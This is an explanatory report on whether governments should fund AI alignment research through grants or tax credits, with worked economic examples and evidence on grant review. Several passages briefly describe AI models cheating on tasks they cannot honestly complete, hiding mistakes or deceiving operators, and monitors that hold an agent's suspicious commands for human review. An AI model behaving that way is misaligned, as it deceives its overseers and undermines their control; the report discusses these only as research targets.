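# Grants and Tax Incentives as Ways to Fund AI Alignment Research

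## Grants, tax credits and alignment research: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable. Some of its benefits go to people who never pay for it, so companies may do less of it than society would want. Governments can add public money through direct grants, where officials or their reviewers select projects to fund, or through tax credits, which reduce the tax owed by any company whose spending meets criteria set in law. Governments used both tools long before people worried about AI. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, put US federal spending on research and development (R&D) at roughly $150 billion a year, spread over more than a dozen kinds of instrument.

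### What alignment research is, and who does it

The UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended". The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is more specific. The institute, a government body, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project, which supports work on either of two problems.

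One problem is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. A team working on this might build a second model that checks every command an AI coding agent issues and holds suspicious ones until a person has reviewed them. The other problem is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. A team might change how it rewards a model in training, then give the model tasks it cannot honestly complete and count how often it cheats.

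Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems able to do more, whether or not it also makes them safer. Plenty of work advances both alignment and capability. For example, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is better aligned and also easier to sell. This overlap makes it difficult to write a tax rule that defines which spending qualifies.

AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do alignment research, and they often fund it together. Backers of the Alignment Project, a fund for this research, include the British and Canadian AI institutes, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK AI Security Institute says the fund awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each.

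The choice between a grant and a tax credit depends partly on who does the research, because a grant can go to a university, charity or company, while a tax credit helps only organizations that owe tax. Universities and charities usually owe little or no tax, as do young companies that have not yet made a profit. A refundable credit avoids this problem because the government pays out in cash any part of the credit that exceeds the tax owed.

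### Why useful research can go undone

Economists describe knowledge as a public good, or close to one, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep others from using it. A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people or firms that did not pay for the research. Appropriability is the share of a project's value that its funder can capture.

Mahaffy (2013), in *The Case for Tax*, illustrates this with a stylised version of Ford's moving assembly line. An executive can spend $100,000 on a research project with a 50% chance of earning Ford $150,000. The project is worth $75,000 to Ford on average, so a profit-maximising executive turns it down. But success would also bring Ford's competitors $150,000 in productivity gains, because they would copy the method. The expected value to society is therefore $150,000, which is $50,000 more than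 the cost. Appropriability is one half and the expected spillover is $75,000, so society should be willing to pay up to $75,000 to get the research done. Ford would need $25,000 to break even.

Alignment research could have the same structure. If a company publishes a good method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models, its rivals can use the method too, and it may protect people who are not anyone's customers. It is harder to say how large this spillover is in practice.

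A large spillover justifies a subsidy only if the subsidy also has additionality, meaning that it leads to research that would not have happened without it. Suppose success would earn Ford $250,000 instead of $150,000. The project would then be worth $125,000 to Ford on average, and Ford would go ahead without help. Its competitors would gain as much as before, but a $25,000 subsidy would lead to no additional research.

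Additionality is hard to observe because nobody sees what the company would have done without the subsidy. Delmotte (2022), in *The Case Against Tax Subsidies in Innovation Policy*, quotes the tax scholars Stephen Shay, Clifton Fleming and Robert Peroni on the difficulty of identifying research that companies would not undertake without the tax incentive. A subsidy can also fail to produce new research because of relabelling, where a company reports existing or unrelated spending as qualifying research to claim the money.

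### One $10 million project, two routes

Say an AI company is considering a $10 million project to build monitoring tools for AI agents.

A grant programme starts with a call for proposals that sets out the topic, the eligible applicants and the size of awards. The call for the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* typically offers £50,000 to £1 million per project, with room for larger awards, so $10 million would be unusual there. The company describes its research question, method, staff and budget. Reviewers then judge whether the problem matters, the approach could work and the team can carry it out. If the proposal wins, the funder and the company sign an agreement, and the funder pays upfront or reimburses costs as they arise. The company reports what it spent and found. The grant may cover the whole $10 million, and the company does not have to succeed to keep it.

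A company claiming a research tax credit chooses and pays for the project itself, then works out at tax time which costs qualify. The standard credit under the U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* is an incremental credit, meaning that it rewards only spending above a benchmark. It equals 20% of qualified research expenses above a base amount. Qualified expenses include supplies and researchers' wages. The research must be technological in nature, involve a process of experimentation, and aim to improve a product, process or piece of software that the company sells or uses in its business. Research that meets these requirements qualifies even if it fails. As Mahaffy explains, the company needs no advance approval, but it must have the documents ready in case of an audit.

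If the company's other research spending already reaches its base, and every dollar of the new project qualifies, the credit is $2 million. The company pays the other $8 million, leaving aside how the credit affects the rest of its tax return.

Suppose the $10 million project would be worth $5 million to the company and $100 million to everyone else. With a 20% credit, the company would still lose $3 million, so it would not go ahead. With a full grant, it would. Now suppose the project is worth $11 million to the company. It would have gone ahead even without the $2 million credit. The credit changes the decision only if the project is worth between $8 million and $10 million to the company, whatever it is worth to the public.

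### Why a credit is worth more than a deduction

A tax credit comes off the tax that a company owes. A deduction comes off its taxable income, so it saves only the tax rate times its size. The US federal corporate rate is 21%. For a company with $50 million in taxable income:

| | Taxable income | Tax owed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax break | $50 million | $10.5 million | none |
| $1 million deduction | $49 million | $10.29 million | $210,000 |
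| $1 million credit | $50 million | $9.5 million | $1 million |

The company would need a deduction of about $4.76 million to match the savings from a $1 million credit. A deduction also loses value when the tax rate falls. Mahaffy, writing when the rate was 35%, gives the example of Ford saving $35,000 from a $100,000 research deduction. At 21%, Ford would save $21,000. A credit of fixed size saves the same amount at either rate, as long as the company owes enough tax to use it.

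The United States introduced a research tax credit in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). For most of that period, companies could also deduct research costs in the year they spent the money instead of spreading the deduction over several years. Immediate deduction helps mainly because a tax saving today is worth more than the same saving later.

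### Who decides, when, and who pays

Patents and prizes reward research too. In *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate* (2013), the legal scholars Daniel Hemel and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette argued that scholars had focused on patents versus prizes and largely neglected tax incentives. Their framework compares all of these tools using three questions about any transfer to innovators: who decides its size, when the innovator receives it, and who pays.

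| Instrument | Who decides the size | When it arrives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | Government, project by project | Before anyone knows the results | All taxpayers |
| Tax credit | The company's spending, under a general rule | Before anyone knows the results | All taxpayers |
| Fixed prize | Government | Only after success | All taxpayers |
| Patent | The market, under a general rule | Only after success | Users of the technology, through higher prices |

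Grants and tax credits differ only in who decides which projects to fund. Hemel and Ouellette think grants may be the best choice where the government is better at evaluating projects. Credits may be better where companies have private information about their projects' prospects and limited access to outside capital, because a company can act on what it knows without first convincing an official.

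Ouellette's 2015 follow-up, *Patentable Subject Matter and Nonpatent Innovation Incentives*, treats the question of who decides as a spectrum and puts technology-specific tax credits in the middle. A credit for alignment research alone would belong there, because the company would pick the project but the government would first have to decide what counts as alignment research.

Delmotte argues that tax credits are not "market-set". Under a patent, the inventor's reward depends on what buyers will pay for the finished product. A credit is given at the time of investment, when nobody knows what the research will be worth, and the government still has to choose which activities to favour and how generously. He has a point, because a 20% credit pays the same on $1 million of brilliant work as on $1 million of useless work. His preferred remedy, relying on patents and stable property rights, looks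 weaker for alignment, since a patent helps only if people will pay to use the discovery. Mahaffy's counterexample is the surgical checklist, which is hard to make money from even with patent protection, and a test for whether an AI system deceives its operators might well be similar.

In *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, a summary of Hemel and Ouellette's article, Abbott (2013) reports their view that charging users suits luxury goods better than goods such as malaria vaccines, which have great social value but poor market demand. Alignment research seems closer to the vaccines, at least to the extent that it protects people who never buy the AI product.

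In *Innovation Policy Pluralism*, Hemel and Ouellette (2019) distinguish the incentive to produce knowledge from the rules about who may use it, and point out that governments can combine the two in different ways. A company could take public money for alignment research and then patent the result or keep it secret. If a government funds the research for its spillovers, it may want to make publication a condition.

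### $1 now or $10 on success

Under ideal conditions, the choice between grants, tax credits, prizes and patents would not matter much. *Innovation Law Beyond IP* (Ouellette 2014) gives the example of a project with a 1 in 10 chance of success and an expected return $1 below its expected cost. The government can close the gap with a $1 grant or tax credit at the start, or with a prize or patent that pays $10 if the project succeeds, which is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1 on average. The innovator should be indifferent between these options, and the expected cost to society is $1 either way.

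The example assumes that innovators are rational and do not mind risk, and that the government can tailor every reward perfectly. It also leaves out administrative costs and deadweight loss, which is the value lost when taxes or high prices discourage worthwhile activity. Under real conditions, the equivalence fails in several ways.

- Delay. Companies usually discount the future more heavily than society does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that success takes five years, the company discounts at 10% a year and society at 3%. The $10 prize would have to rise to about $16.11 to be worth $1 to the company today. Its expected cost to society, in today's money, would be about $1.39.
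- Risk and lack of capital. A small firm may prefer a certain $1 to a 1-in-10 chance of $10, or may simply be unable to fund years of work while it waits. An ordinary tax credit eases this only in part, because the company spends first and claims later. The same goes for a grant that reimburses costs.
- Optimism. An inventor who believes that the odds are 1 in 5 will go ahead for a $5 prize, which costs the public only 50 cents on average. But the same optimism draws people into projects that were never worth doing. Ouellette also doubts that it makes up for risk aversion and scarce capital, since private returns on R&D exceed those on ordinary investment, a sign that companies are passing up good projects.
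- Ignorance of the gap. Somebody has to know that the project is short by $1. A flat credit pays the same percentage whether a project is short by $1, by $5 or not at all. Grant reviewers can try to tell these cases apart, but they depend on applicants who have every reason to exaggerate their need, and peer review has weaknesses of its own, including a bias against novel ideas.

Paying for results also requires a definition of success. Clancy and colleagues use the example of a policymaker who knows that AI systems pose safety risks but can't specify what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. Without such a test, nobody can say when to pay out the $10. Grants and tax credits avoid this problem by paying for the work. A general research credit requires the least from officials, who don't even need to name the problem they want solved, but for the same reason it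 gives them very little control over whether the extra research goes into alignment or something else.

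## Whether companies spend too little on alignment research, and why

A subsidy for alignment research is worthwhile only if companies would otherwise do too little of it. Economists have argued since around 1960 that markets underinvest in most kinds of research, and they later tried to measure the shortfall. The argument fits some kinds of alignment research very well and others hardly at all.

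### Why markets underinvest in research

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private profit and benefit to society often coincide for applied work with a predictable result. They diverge for basic research, because the findings may turn out to be useful in another industry, or only as a starting point for more research. Nelson thought that companies with a wide range of products were more likely to fund basic research, since they have more chances to use the findings.

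Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. The first buyer can also pass on copies at almost no cost. Patents only partly solve these problems. Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, every researcher who then thinks of testing related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those researchers find.

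Much alignment research produces findings that others can use without paying for them. For example, if a team finds that a popular way of training AI models also teaches them to hide their mistakes, academics can start looking for the same flaw elsewhere.

Arrow gave two more reasons for underinvestment. The first is that research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against a failed project, because an insured company would have less reason to make the project succeed. The second is that information has increasing returns in use, meaning it costs the same to produce whether one company uses it or a thousand do. Any price above the cost of passing it on therefore excludes some people who would have benefited from using it.

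A company can profit more from a safety method by keeping it secret, but then its rivals' systems stay less safe than they could be. Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, and concluded that the government or another body that doesn't have to make a profit would need to pay for research.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of both papers but had come to think that "market failure" was an incomplete explanation of why public research exists. He argued that universities have their own traditions and ways of judging work, and that they are better than company labs at making findings fully public. If he is right, it matters who does alignment research as well as who pays for it.

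He had also changed his mind about uncertainty. Both early papers treated research as a gamble with known odds, but researchers often don't imagine the path their work will take. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Trying to explain the difference led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. A company deciding whether to fund a project like that can't estimate its value just by multiplying a payoff by a probability.

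### How large the gap is

*A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) describes several ways to measure how much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it. The best-known case study is Zvi Griliches's 1958 work on hybrid corn, which estimated that, as of 1955, the average dollar spent on research returned 700% a year to society. Seed and corn producers kept almost none of that return, and consumers got the rest through lower prices and higher output. But Griliches compared this to calculating the return on a successful oil well. A fair estimate would also count the money spent on research that failed.

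Later studies avoid picking winners by using data on many companies at once. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how close each pair of companies is in technology, for example by comparing the types of patents they hold.
2. Add up the research spending of all the other companies, giving more weight to those that are technologically close.
3. Check whether a company's productivity rises after its technological neighbours spend more.
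4. Separately measure which companies sell competing products, because a competitor's research can hurt a company by taking its customers.

The return to research is hard to measure because companies spend more on research when prospects are good, and good prospects raise productivity anyway. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) dealt with this by using quasi-experiments, events that changed research spending for reasons unrelated to those prospects. Lucking and colleagues (2018) later applied the production-function approach to three decades of data on US companies and estimated the social return to R&D at about 60% and the private return at about 15%. On those figures, a company captures about a quarter of the return on its research.

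Companies can also do too much research, if its main effect is to take customers from one another. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a drug company that spends billions on a medicine only slightly better than a rival's and captures nearly the whole market, which greatly benefits shareholders but does little for patients. Two AI companies could similarly spend heavily to make their chatbots a little more agreeable, each hoping to win the other's users. The 60% figure suggests that, across the economy, this effect is smaller than the benefit from shared knowledge.

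The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on US government support for computing research, similarly found that despite serious theoretical objections to public support for R&D, the evidence still favoured the presumption that markets do too little of it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) adds that each new piece of validated knowledge greatly increases the number of ways to combine ideas, so the return on research may grow as knowledge accumulates. Early work in a young field would then have value that nobody can see at the time, because it makes later work more productive.

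None of this measures alignment research. The US estimates average over many industries and predate today's AI products. They also count gains in other companies' productivity, so they would miss the value of preventing accidents.

### Benefits to rivals and benefits to bystanders

A company that pays for alignment research may not profit from two of its benefits, the savings to rivals who copy the work and the accidents it prevents for other people. Suppose a company invents a monitor that stops AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. Rival developers can copy the design instead of paying to invent their own. The people whose computers stay secure also benefit, though most of them may never have bought anything from an AI company.

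These benefits can occur separately. The world's only AI company would have no rivals to copy its monitor, but it would still undervalue the monitor because strangers would bear most of the harm from a break-in. A cheaper way to train a polite customer-service chatbot could save rival companies a lot of money without protecting any bystanders.

A research subsidy deals fairly directly with copying. The company can't charge its rivals for what they learn from its research, so the government pays part of the cost on everyone's behalf. The research protects bystanders only if someone uses the findings.

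Suppose the monitor now exists and costs $5 million a year to run. Each year it prevents an expected $2 million of harm to the company, in lost customers and legal bills, and $20 million of harm to other people. Running it would leave society $17 million a year better off, but the company would lose $3 million a year, so it leaves the monitor switched off, even if the government paid for all the research. A subsidy can help if it leads to a cheaper monitor, say one that costs $1 million a year to run. Otherwise the company needs another reason to run the monitor, such as a legal requirement or liability for the harm.

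Liability would also give the company more reason to fund the research, since using the result would now save it $22 million a year. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so damages beyond its value don't cost its owners anything extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the reasons why AI developers may take too little care over catastrophic risks. Liability also doesn't make rivals pay for a method they have copied. There is a reasonable case for using liability alongside research subsidies.

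### Three projects and a 25% credit

Suppose a company that cares only about profit is considering three alignment projects, each costing $10 million. The government offers a tax credit worth 25% of the cost. If the company can use the whole credit, it pays $7.5 million for each project it chooses to do.

| Project | Value to the company | Value to society, including the company | Company's gain without a subsidy | Company's gain with the credit |
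|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 million | $15 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| B | $8 million | $40 million | −$2 million | $0.5 million |
| C | $1 million | $100 million | −$9 million | −$6.5 million |

The company would have done A anyway, so it just gains $2.5 million from the credit. The credit makes B worthwhile. C remains a clear loss, so the company doesn't do it, even though C is worth far more to society than A and B combined.

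The credit is still worthwhile overall. The government gives up $5 million in tax, and although half of that has no effect on research, the other half leads to one extra project, which costs $10 million and is worth $40 million to society.

Raising the rate enough to fix the problem with C would create new problems. The company would need a 90% credit just to break even on C, and at that rate the government would also pay $9 million towards A. Worse, the company would profit from any $10 million project worth more than $1 million to it. It might go ahead with one worth $2 million to itself and nothing to anybody else, which would waste $8 million of society's resources.

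Officials can give a grant to C alone. In principle, $9 million would be enough for the company to break even, while a university with no product to sell might need the full $10 million. Either way, society gains $90 million after the cost of the research. This assumes that officials can recognise projects like C.

The pattern is less stark in practice than in these numbers. A project can be very valuable to society and still make the company plenty of money, in which case it needs no subsidy. A project also isn't worth funding just because the company would gain little from it. Some research is worth $1 million to the company and $1 million to everyone else combined, so nobody should spend $10 million on it.

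### Where real alignment research falls

Training that makes today's products more reliable belongs near A. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, and customers quickly notice the difference.

Work that helps the company somewhat and others a great deal falls near B. Tools for controlling AI agents that might misbehave and tests for dangerous capabilities probably belong here. A developer has its own reasons to want both, but rivals can use the published methods, and some of the protection goes to people outside the market. Interpretability, the study of what is going on inside a model, is harder to place. It could help engineers fix products next year, or mainly produce knowledge that benefits everyone much later.

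Theory that isn't tied to a product belongs most naturally in C, such as research into how to prove mathematically that a future AI system will stay within certain limits. The proof might only apply to systems built completely differently from anything the company sells. If the research succeeded, every developer could use it.

Projects can move along this scale. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential paper on learning from human preferences in 2017, years before anyone sold a popular chatbot trained that way. It would have been hard to justify the work under a strict profit test at the time, but now it looks like a clear example of A. This illustrates Nelson's point about uncertainty, and it means a company may badly overestimate or underestimate a project's value.

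Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, similarly distinguishes routine from exploratory safety research. He regards RLHF and its descendants as marginal improvements to established techniques, which companies have refined extensively. But many experts doubt that such refinements will be enough for more capable systems, and some want to rethink how developers build AI altogether. Primary research has large upfront costs, before anyone knows whether it will work, and algorithms and other intangible assets tend to produce more spillovers than physical ones. Trout strongly suspects that the market undersupplies exploratory work, and says that public grants "remain essential". He infers the undersupply from the features of the research and does not measure it.

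Trout proposes requiring AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, perhaps through a single insurer that they own jointly. That insurer could fund safety research for all of them. Since every developer would pay into it, much less of the benefit would go to companies that hadn't contributed. Trout thinks this could support research on controlling untrustworthy agents, dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability. But he doesn't expect insurers to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products, so much of what falls under C would still need a grant.

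A dominant AI developer might also capture more of the benefit of its research because fewer rivals could copy it. Arrow accepted that monopoly could help in this way, but he pointed out that a company that already has most of the customers gains less from giving them something better. If an invention would raise a monopolist's earnings from $50 million a year to $60 million, it is worth only the extra $10 million to the monopolist. In a competitive industry, an outside inventor who could charge for a large enough improvement might collect the full $60 million in royalties.

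### Alignment as a commercial advantage

Companies may pay for alignment anyway because aligned systems sell. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes this case in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from early 2025. The essay challenges the idea of an "alignment tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It argues that a model that reliably does what its users want is a better product, so the tax may be small or even negative.

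RLHF is the best evidence for this. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and the leading developers adopted it because they couldn't compete without it. AE Studio also lists ten recent studies in which methods related to alignment improved performance. In one, models trained on about 50,000 examples to criticise wrong answers to mathematics problems matched models trained on far more data. In another, a small add-on model corrected larger models' answers, making them more helpful and less harmful.

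AE Studio picked these studies to support its argument, so they don't show how often alignment work improves performance. Several are mainly about getting more mathematics problems right, and it is debatable whether that counts as alignment research. Still, the studies make it hard to claim that safety always reduces performance.

The comparison with clean energy supports the commercial case less than it seems to. The price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* partly credits deliberate research and policy support for making renewables cheap. The essay also calls for government funding for neglected alignment ideas, modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA, and concedes that the methods it lists are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. So even these advocates of the commercial case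 think some worthwhile research needs outside money.

If they are right about projects like A, that is mainly a problem for tax credits, because a grant programme could avoid funding such projects.

Commercial pressure also depends on which problems customers can detect. They can find out whether a chatbot makes things up, because public reviewers and benchmarks test for it. They have much more trouble telling whether a system would deceive its operators in some rare situation that hasn't come up. A developer therefore has a much clearer commercial reason to fix the first problem than the second.

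### A model of who pays for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks what profit-seeking companies would do if safety failures cost them money. The model has one company that provides an AI system and several competing businesses that use it. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and an agency's reputation would suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

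The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each agency separately. Each agency can pay for extra safety training before competing for customers. In the basic version, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents, but it still has a reason to invest because the agencies will pay more for a safer system.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. This partly supports the commercial argument, but fiercer competition can also cut profits so much that the agencies have less reason to invest.

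The provider is more likely to spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of that value through fees. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $1.5 million and save ten agencies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider can capture half of each agency's saving, it earns $1 million and decides against the training. The agencies would be better off if they paid for it jointly, but each one bargains alone.

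Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of how large the shortfall could be. If the agencies pay a subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the level that would be best for the industry given how the agencies behave. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ describes how well the provider's safety data carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are one half, the provider invests (½)², or a quarter, of the best level.

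A subsidy to the provider would reduce this shortfall, but it wouldn't always make the chatbots safer. If the agencies do some safety training themselves, they cut back when the provider does more, and overall safety stays the same. The subsidy may still save money, because the provider does once what each agency would otherwise do separately. The government would have to subsidise the agencies to raise overall safety in this case. If the agencies do no safety training, subsidising the provider does increase safety.

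Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only less serious errors, which become rarer in a predictable way as companies add training data. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. "Safety investment" here means collecting more data and doing more training, which resembles A or B much more than C. The results help in judging whether a travel agency's chatbot will be reliable enough, but they offer little guidance on who would pay for theory about systems that don't exist yet.

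### Reading what companies spend and publish

A company's total alignment budget is a poor guide to whether it spends too little. It could spend $1 billion on a hundred projects like A and still turn down every project like C. A small budget wouldn't prove underinvestment either, if there were few good projects to fund. It would be more useful to know which worthwhile projects the company rejects, but those rarely appear in its accounts.

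Publication is somewhat more informative about spillovers, because rivals can use a published method immediately. A secret method may reach them only when an employee changes jobs, which Arrow noted as one way information leaks out. But a company could still publish many papers that mostly describe work it needed for its own products.

Companies do pay for some research whose results they can't keep to themselves. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and others back the Alignment Project. A company might contribute because it is concerned about the risks, wants to help its reputation, or hopes to use the results. The profit calculation in the three-project example includes only some of these motives, so it probably overstates how much research companies will refuse to fund.

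Some evidence also suggests that companies spend too little. Trout points out that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, the only team it had dedicated to controlling future systems more capable than humans. The spillover argument predicts that companies will cut this kind of long-term work, although OpenAI's decision could have had other causes. Trout also cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% said that safety research should have higher priority, up from 68% a year earlier.

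The survey used two descriptions of safety research, one of which included biased AI decisions as an example. When that example was included, about as many experts wanted safety research to have more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experts were giving opinions on priorities and did not have to say who should pay.

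## How well governments choose which research to fund

In the three-project example, a grant could pay for project C, which was worth little to the company but a great deal to everyone else, only if officials could recognise its value. Critics of grants doubt that officials can. They often confuse the claim that officials and their reviewers rank proposals badly with the separate claim that grants cost more than they are worth.

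How well a funder ranks proposals is a separate question from whether its grants pay off. A funder that chose proposals by lottery would do no ranking, but its grants could still pay off if most of the proposals were good. A panel could also rank proposals perfectly and still fund nothing useful if all of them were worthless.

### Why officials might choose badly

Bloom and colleagues point out that governments often know less about a project's quality than companies or investors do. Someone who has spent three years on a method for catching deceptive AI models knows which results were hard to reproduce and which parts of the plan are guesses, but the official deciding on the next grant may have only a written proposal and a few reviews. This limited knowledge is a problem even when good projects are short of money, because the government still has to identify them.

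In *New Vaccine Markets I*, the economist Michael Kremer (2001) compared programmes that pay for vaccine research upfront with programmes that pay only for a finished vaccine. He argued that when the money comes first, researchers have an interest in exaggerating the promise of their work. Administrators may then fund ideas with almost no chance of success, or they may stop trusting applicants and turn down good ideas.

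After awarding a grant, a public agency may keep funding a project with disappointing results out of bureaucratic momentum, while a private firm would probably shut it down. Researchers may also drift towards work that helps their careers. Developing a way to make a vaccine in bulk is expensive and fairly dull, and Kremer remarks that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for it. Alignment research also includes dull work, such as checking whether somebody else's safety test still works on a newer model.

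Reviewers who have built their careers on one approach may score it generously and mark down an unfamiliar one. A statistical model of 18,959 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, showed signs that reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions (cited in Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*).

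Politicians may press an agency to spend money in their own districts. Governments can also end a programme abruptly. According to GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research, the US government ended a malaria vaccine programme in early 2025, disrupting an ongoing clinical trial and invalidating results.

People on both sides cite famous cases. Kremer lists supersonic transport, the breeder reactor and the Carter administration's oil shale programme as failures. Bloom and colleagues mention Concorde, but also radar, GPS, jet engines and the internet, which all built on government-sponsored research. We can't use these lists to judge how often governments succeed, because people remember the disasters and triumphs and forget most of the projects in between.

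### A malaria vaccine programme that went wrong

Kremer's main example comes from a 1991 account by Robert Desowitz. In the 1980s, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid three teams to work on a malaria vaccine. In a test on nine volunteers, the first team's candidate protected only two and seemed to have side effects. USAID still announced a "major breakthrough" in 1984 and said a vaccine should be ready within five years.

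The second team's early results were disappointing, but its leader asked for another $2.38 million. The expert consultants who reviewed the request recommended against it. USAID's project director told the agency's procurement office that the experts had endorsed the science, and USAID approved the grant. The team leader moved grant money into his personal account and was later indicted for theft.

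Outside reviewers called the third team's proposal mediocre and unrealistic. The director ignored them and arranged full funding. The team's leader faced charges of diverting grant money, and on the day of his arrest USAID announced it was giving him another $1.65 million.

By 1986 USAID had spent over $60 million with little progress. The director steered a contract for laboratory monkeys to an associate who paid him a kickback, and he later pleaded guilty to several offences. Another institute was supposed to oversee the work independently, but its project manager was the director's lover.

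Kremer accepts that this case is extreme and that many such programmes succeed. The details complicate the argument against expert review, because the experts gave good advice on two of the three teams and an official overrode it. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private funder, did no better with the third team's leader, giving him $750,000 two months before his arrest.

No malaria vaccine existed when Kremer was writing, and the first took 141 years to develop, according to Works in Progress' *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), so the lack of one doesn't prove that USAID backed the wrong science either. It is harder to dismiss his more general point that people who receive money before they deliver anything have reason to be too optimistic, and that officials who have announced a breakthrough have reason to believe them.

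Kremer still thinks upfront funding suits basic research. Scientists with grants have career reasons to publish quickly, whereas a reward for the finished product would encourage them to keep their results secret. A grant also doesn't require anyone to define success in advance, as a prize does. For example, nobody could have specified the Post-it note well enough to offer a prize for it.

### How often officials need to be right

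A government can use the same expected-value test as the Ford executive, but count value to society instead of profit. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $100 million if the idea is sound and nothing otherwise. Its expected value equals its cost when the idea has a 10% chance of being sound, so a programme of such projects breaks even if one in ten succeeds.

The break-even hit rate is the cost of a project divided by its value if it is sound. That cost includes the deadweight loss from raising taxes. If each dollar of tax costs society an extra 30 cents, a figure chosen only for illustration, a $10 million grant costs society $13 million.

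| Value of a $10 million project if sound | Break-even hit rate | With a 30% cost of raising taxes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 65% |
| $50 million | 20% | 26% |
| $100 million | 10% | 13% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2.6% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1.3% |

If a successful project is worth $20 million, officials have to be right at least half the time to break even. If it is worth $1 billion, they can be wrong 98 times out of 100 and still come out ahead. But nobody knows beforehand what a success would be worth, so an applicant can make almost any project look worthwhile by claiming a large enough payoff.

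The hit rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as the skill of the panel. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposals are sound. Choosing at random would give a hit rate of 5%, which is too low for projects worth $100 million. Now suppose a panel approves 30 of the 50 sound proposals and 270 of the 950 unsound ones. Its hit rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. The panel misses 40% of the sound proposals and nine out of ten of its grants fail, but it still breaks even because it is about twice as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one.

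If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were sound, the panel would have to be 11 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one to break even. If 100 were sound, choosing by lottery would break even. A government might therefore gain more from attracting better proposals than from improving its reviews.

Two adjustments make the test harder to pass. First, an unsound project can do harm, for example if a company releases a dangerous model because it passed a flawed safety test. If each unsound project costs society $10 million on top of the grant, the break-even rate in the main example rises from 10% to about 18%. Second, a success counts only if the research would not have happened without the grant.

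A low success rate is also hard to defend in public. If each project has a 10% chance of success and the projects are independent, the chance that ten projects all produce nothing is 35%. Officials who fear that outcome may prefer safer projects, even when riskier ones have a higher average gain. For example, a $10 million project with a 90% chance of being worth $12 million has an average gain of $0.8 million. A $10 million project with a 20% chance of being worth $100 million will probably fail, but its average gain is $10 million.

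### How far reviewers agree

If a proposal's score depends mostly on which reviewers happened to read it, the ranking can't be very accurate. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, though, since they can share a blind spot.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers on the quality of the applications, either in the scores or in the written critiques. Reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

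However, the experiment was a hard test because the reviewers had to separate good proposals from excellent ones, with no really bad ones to agree on. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had eventually funded all of the proposals, some immediately and the rest after revision.

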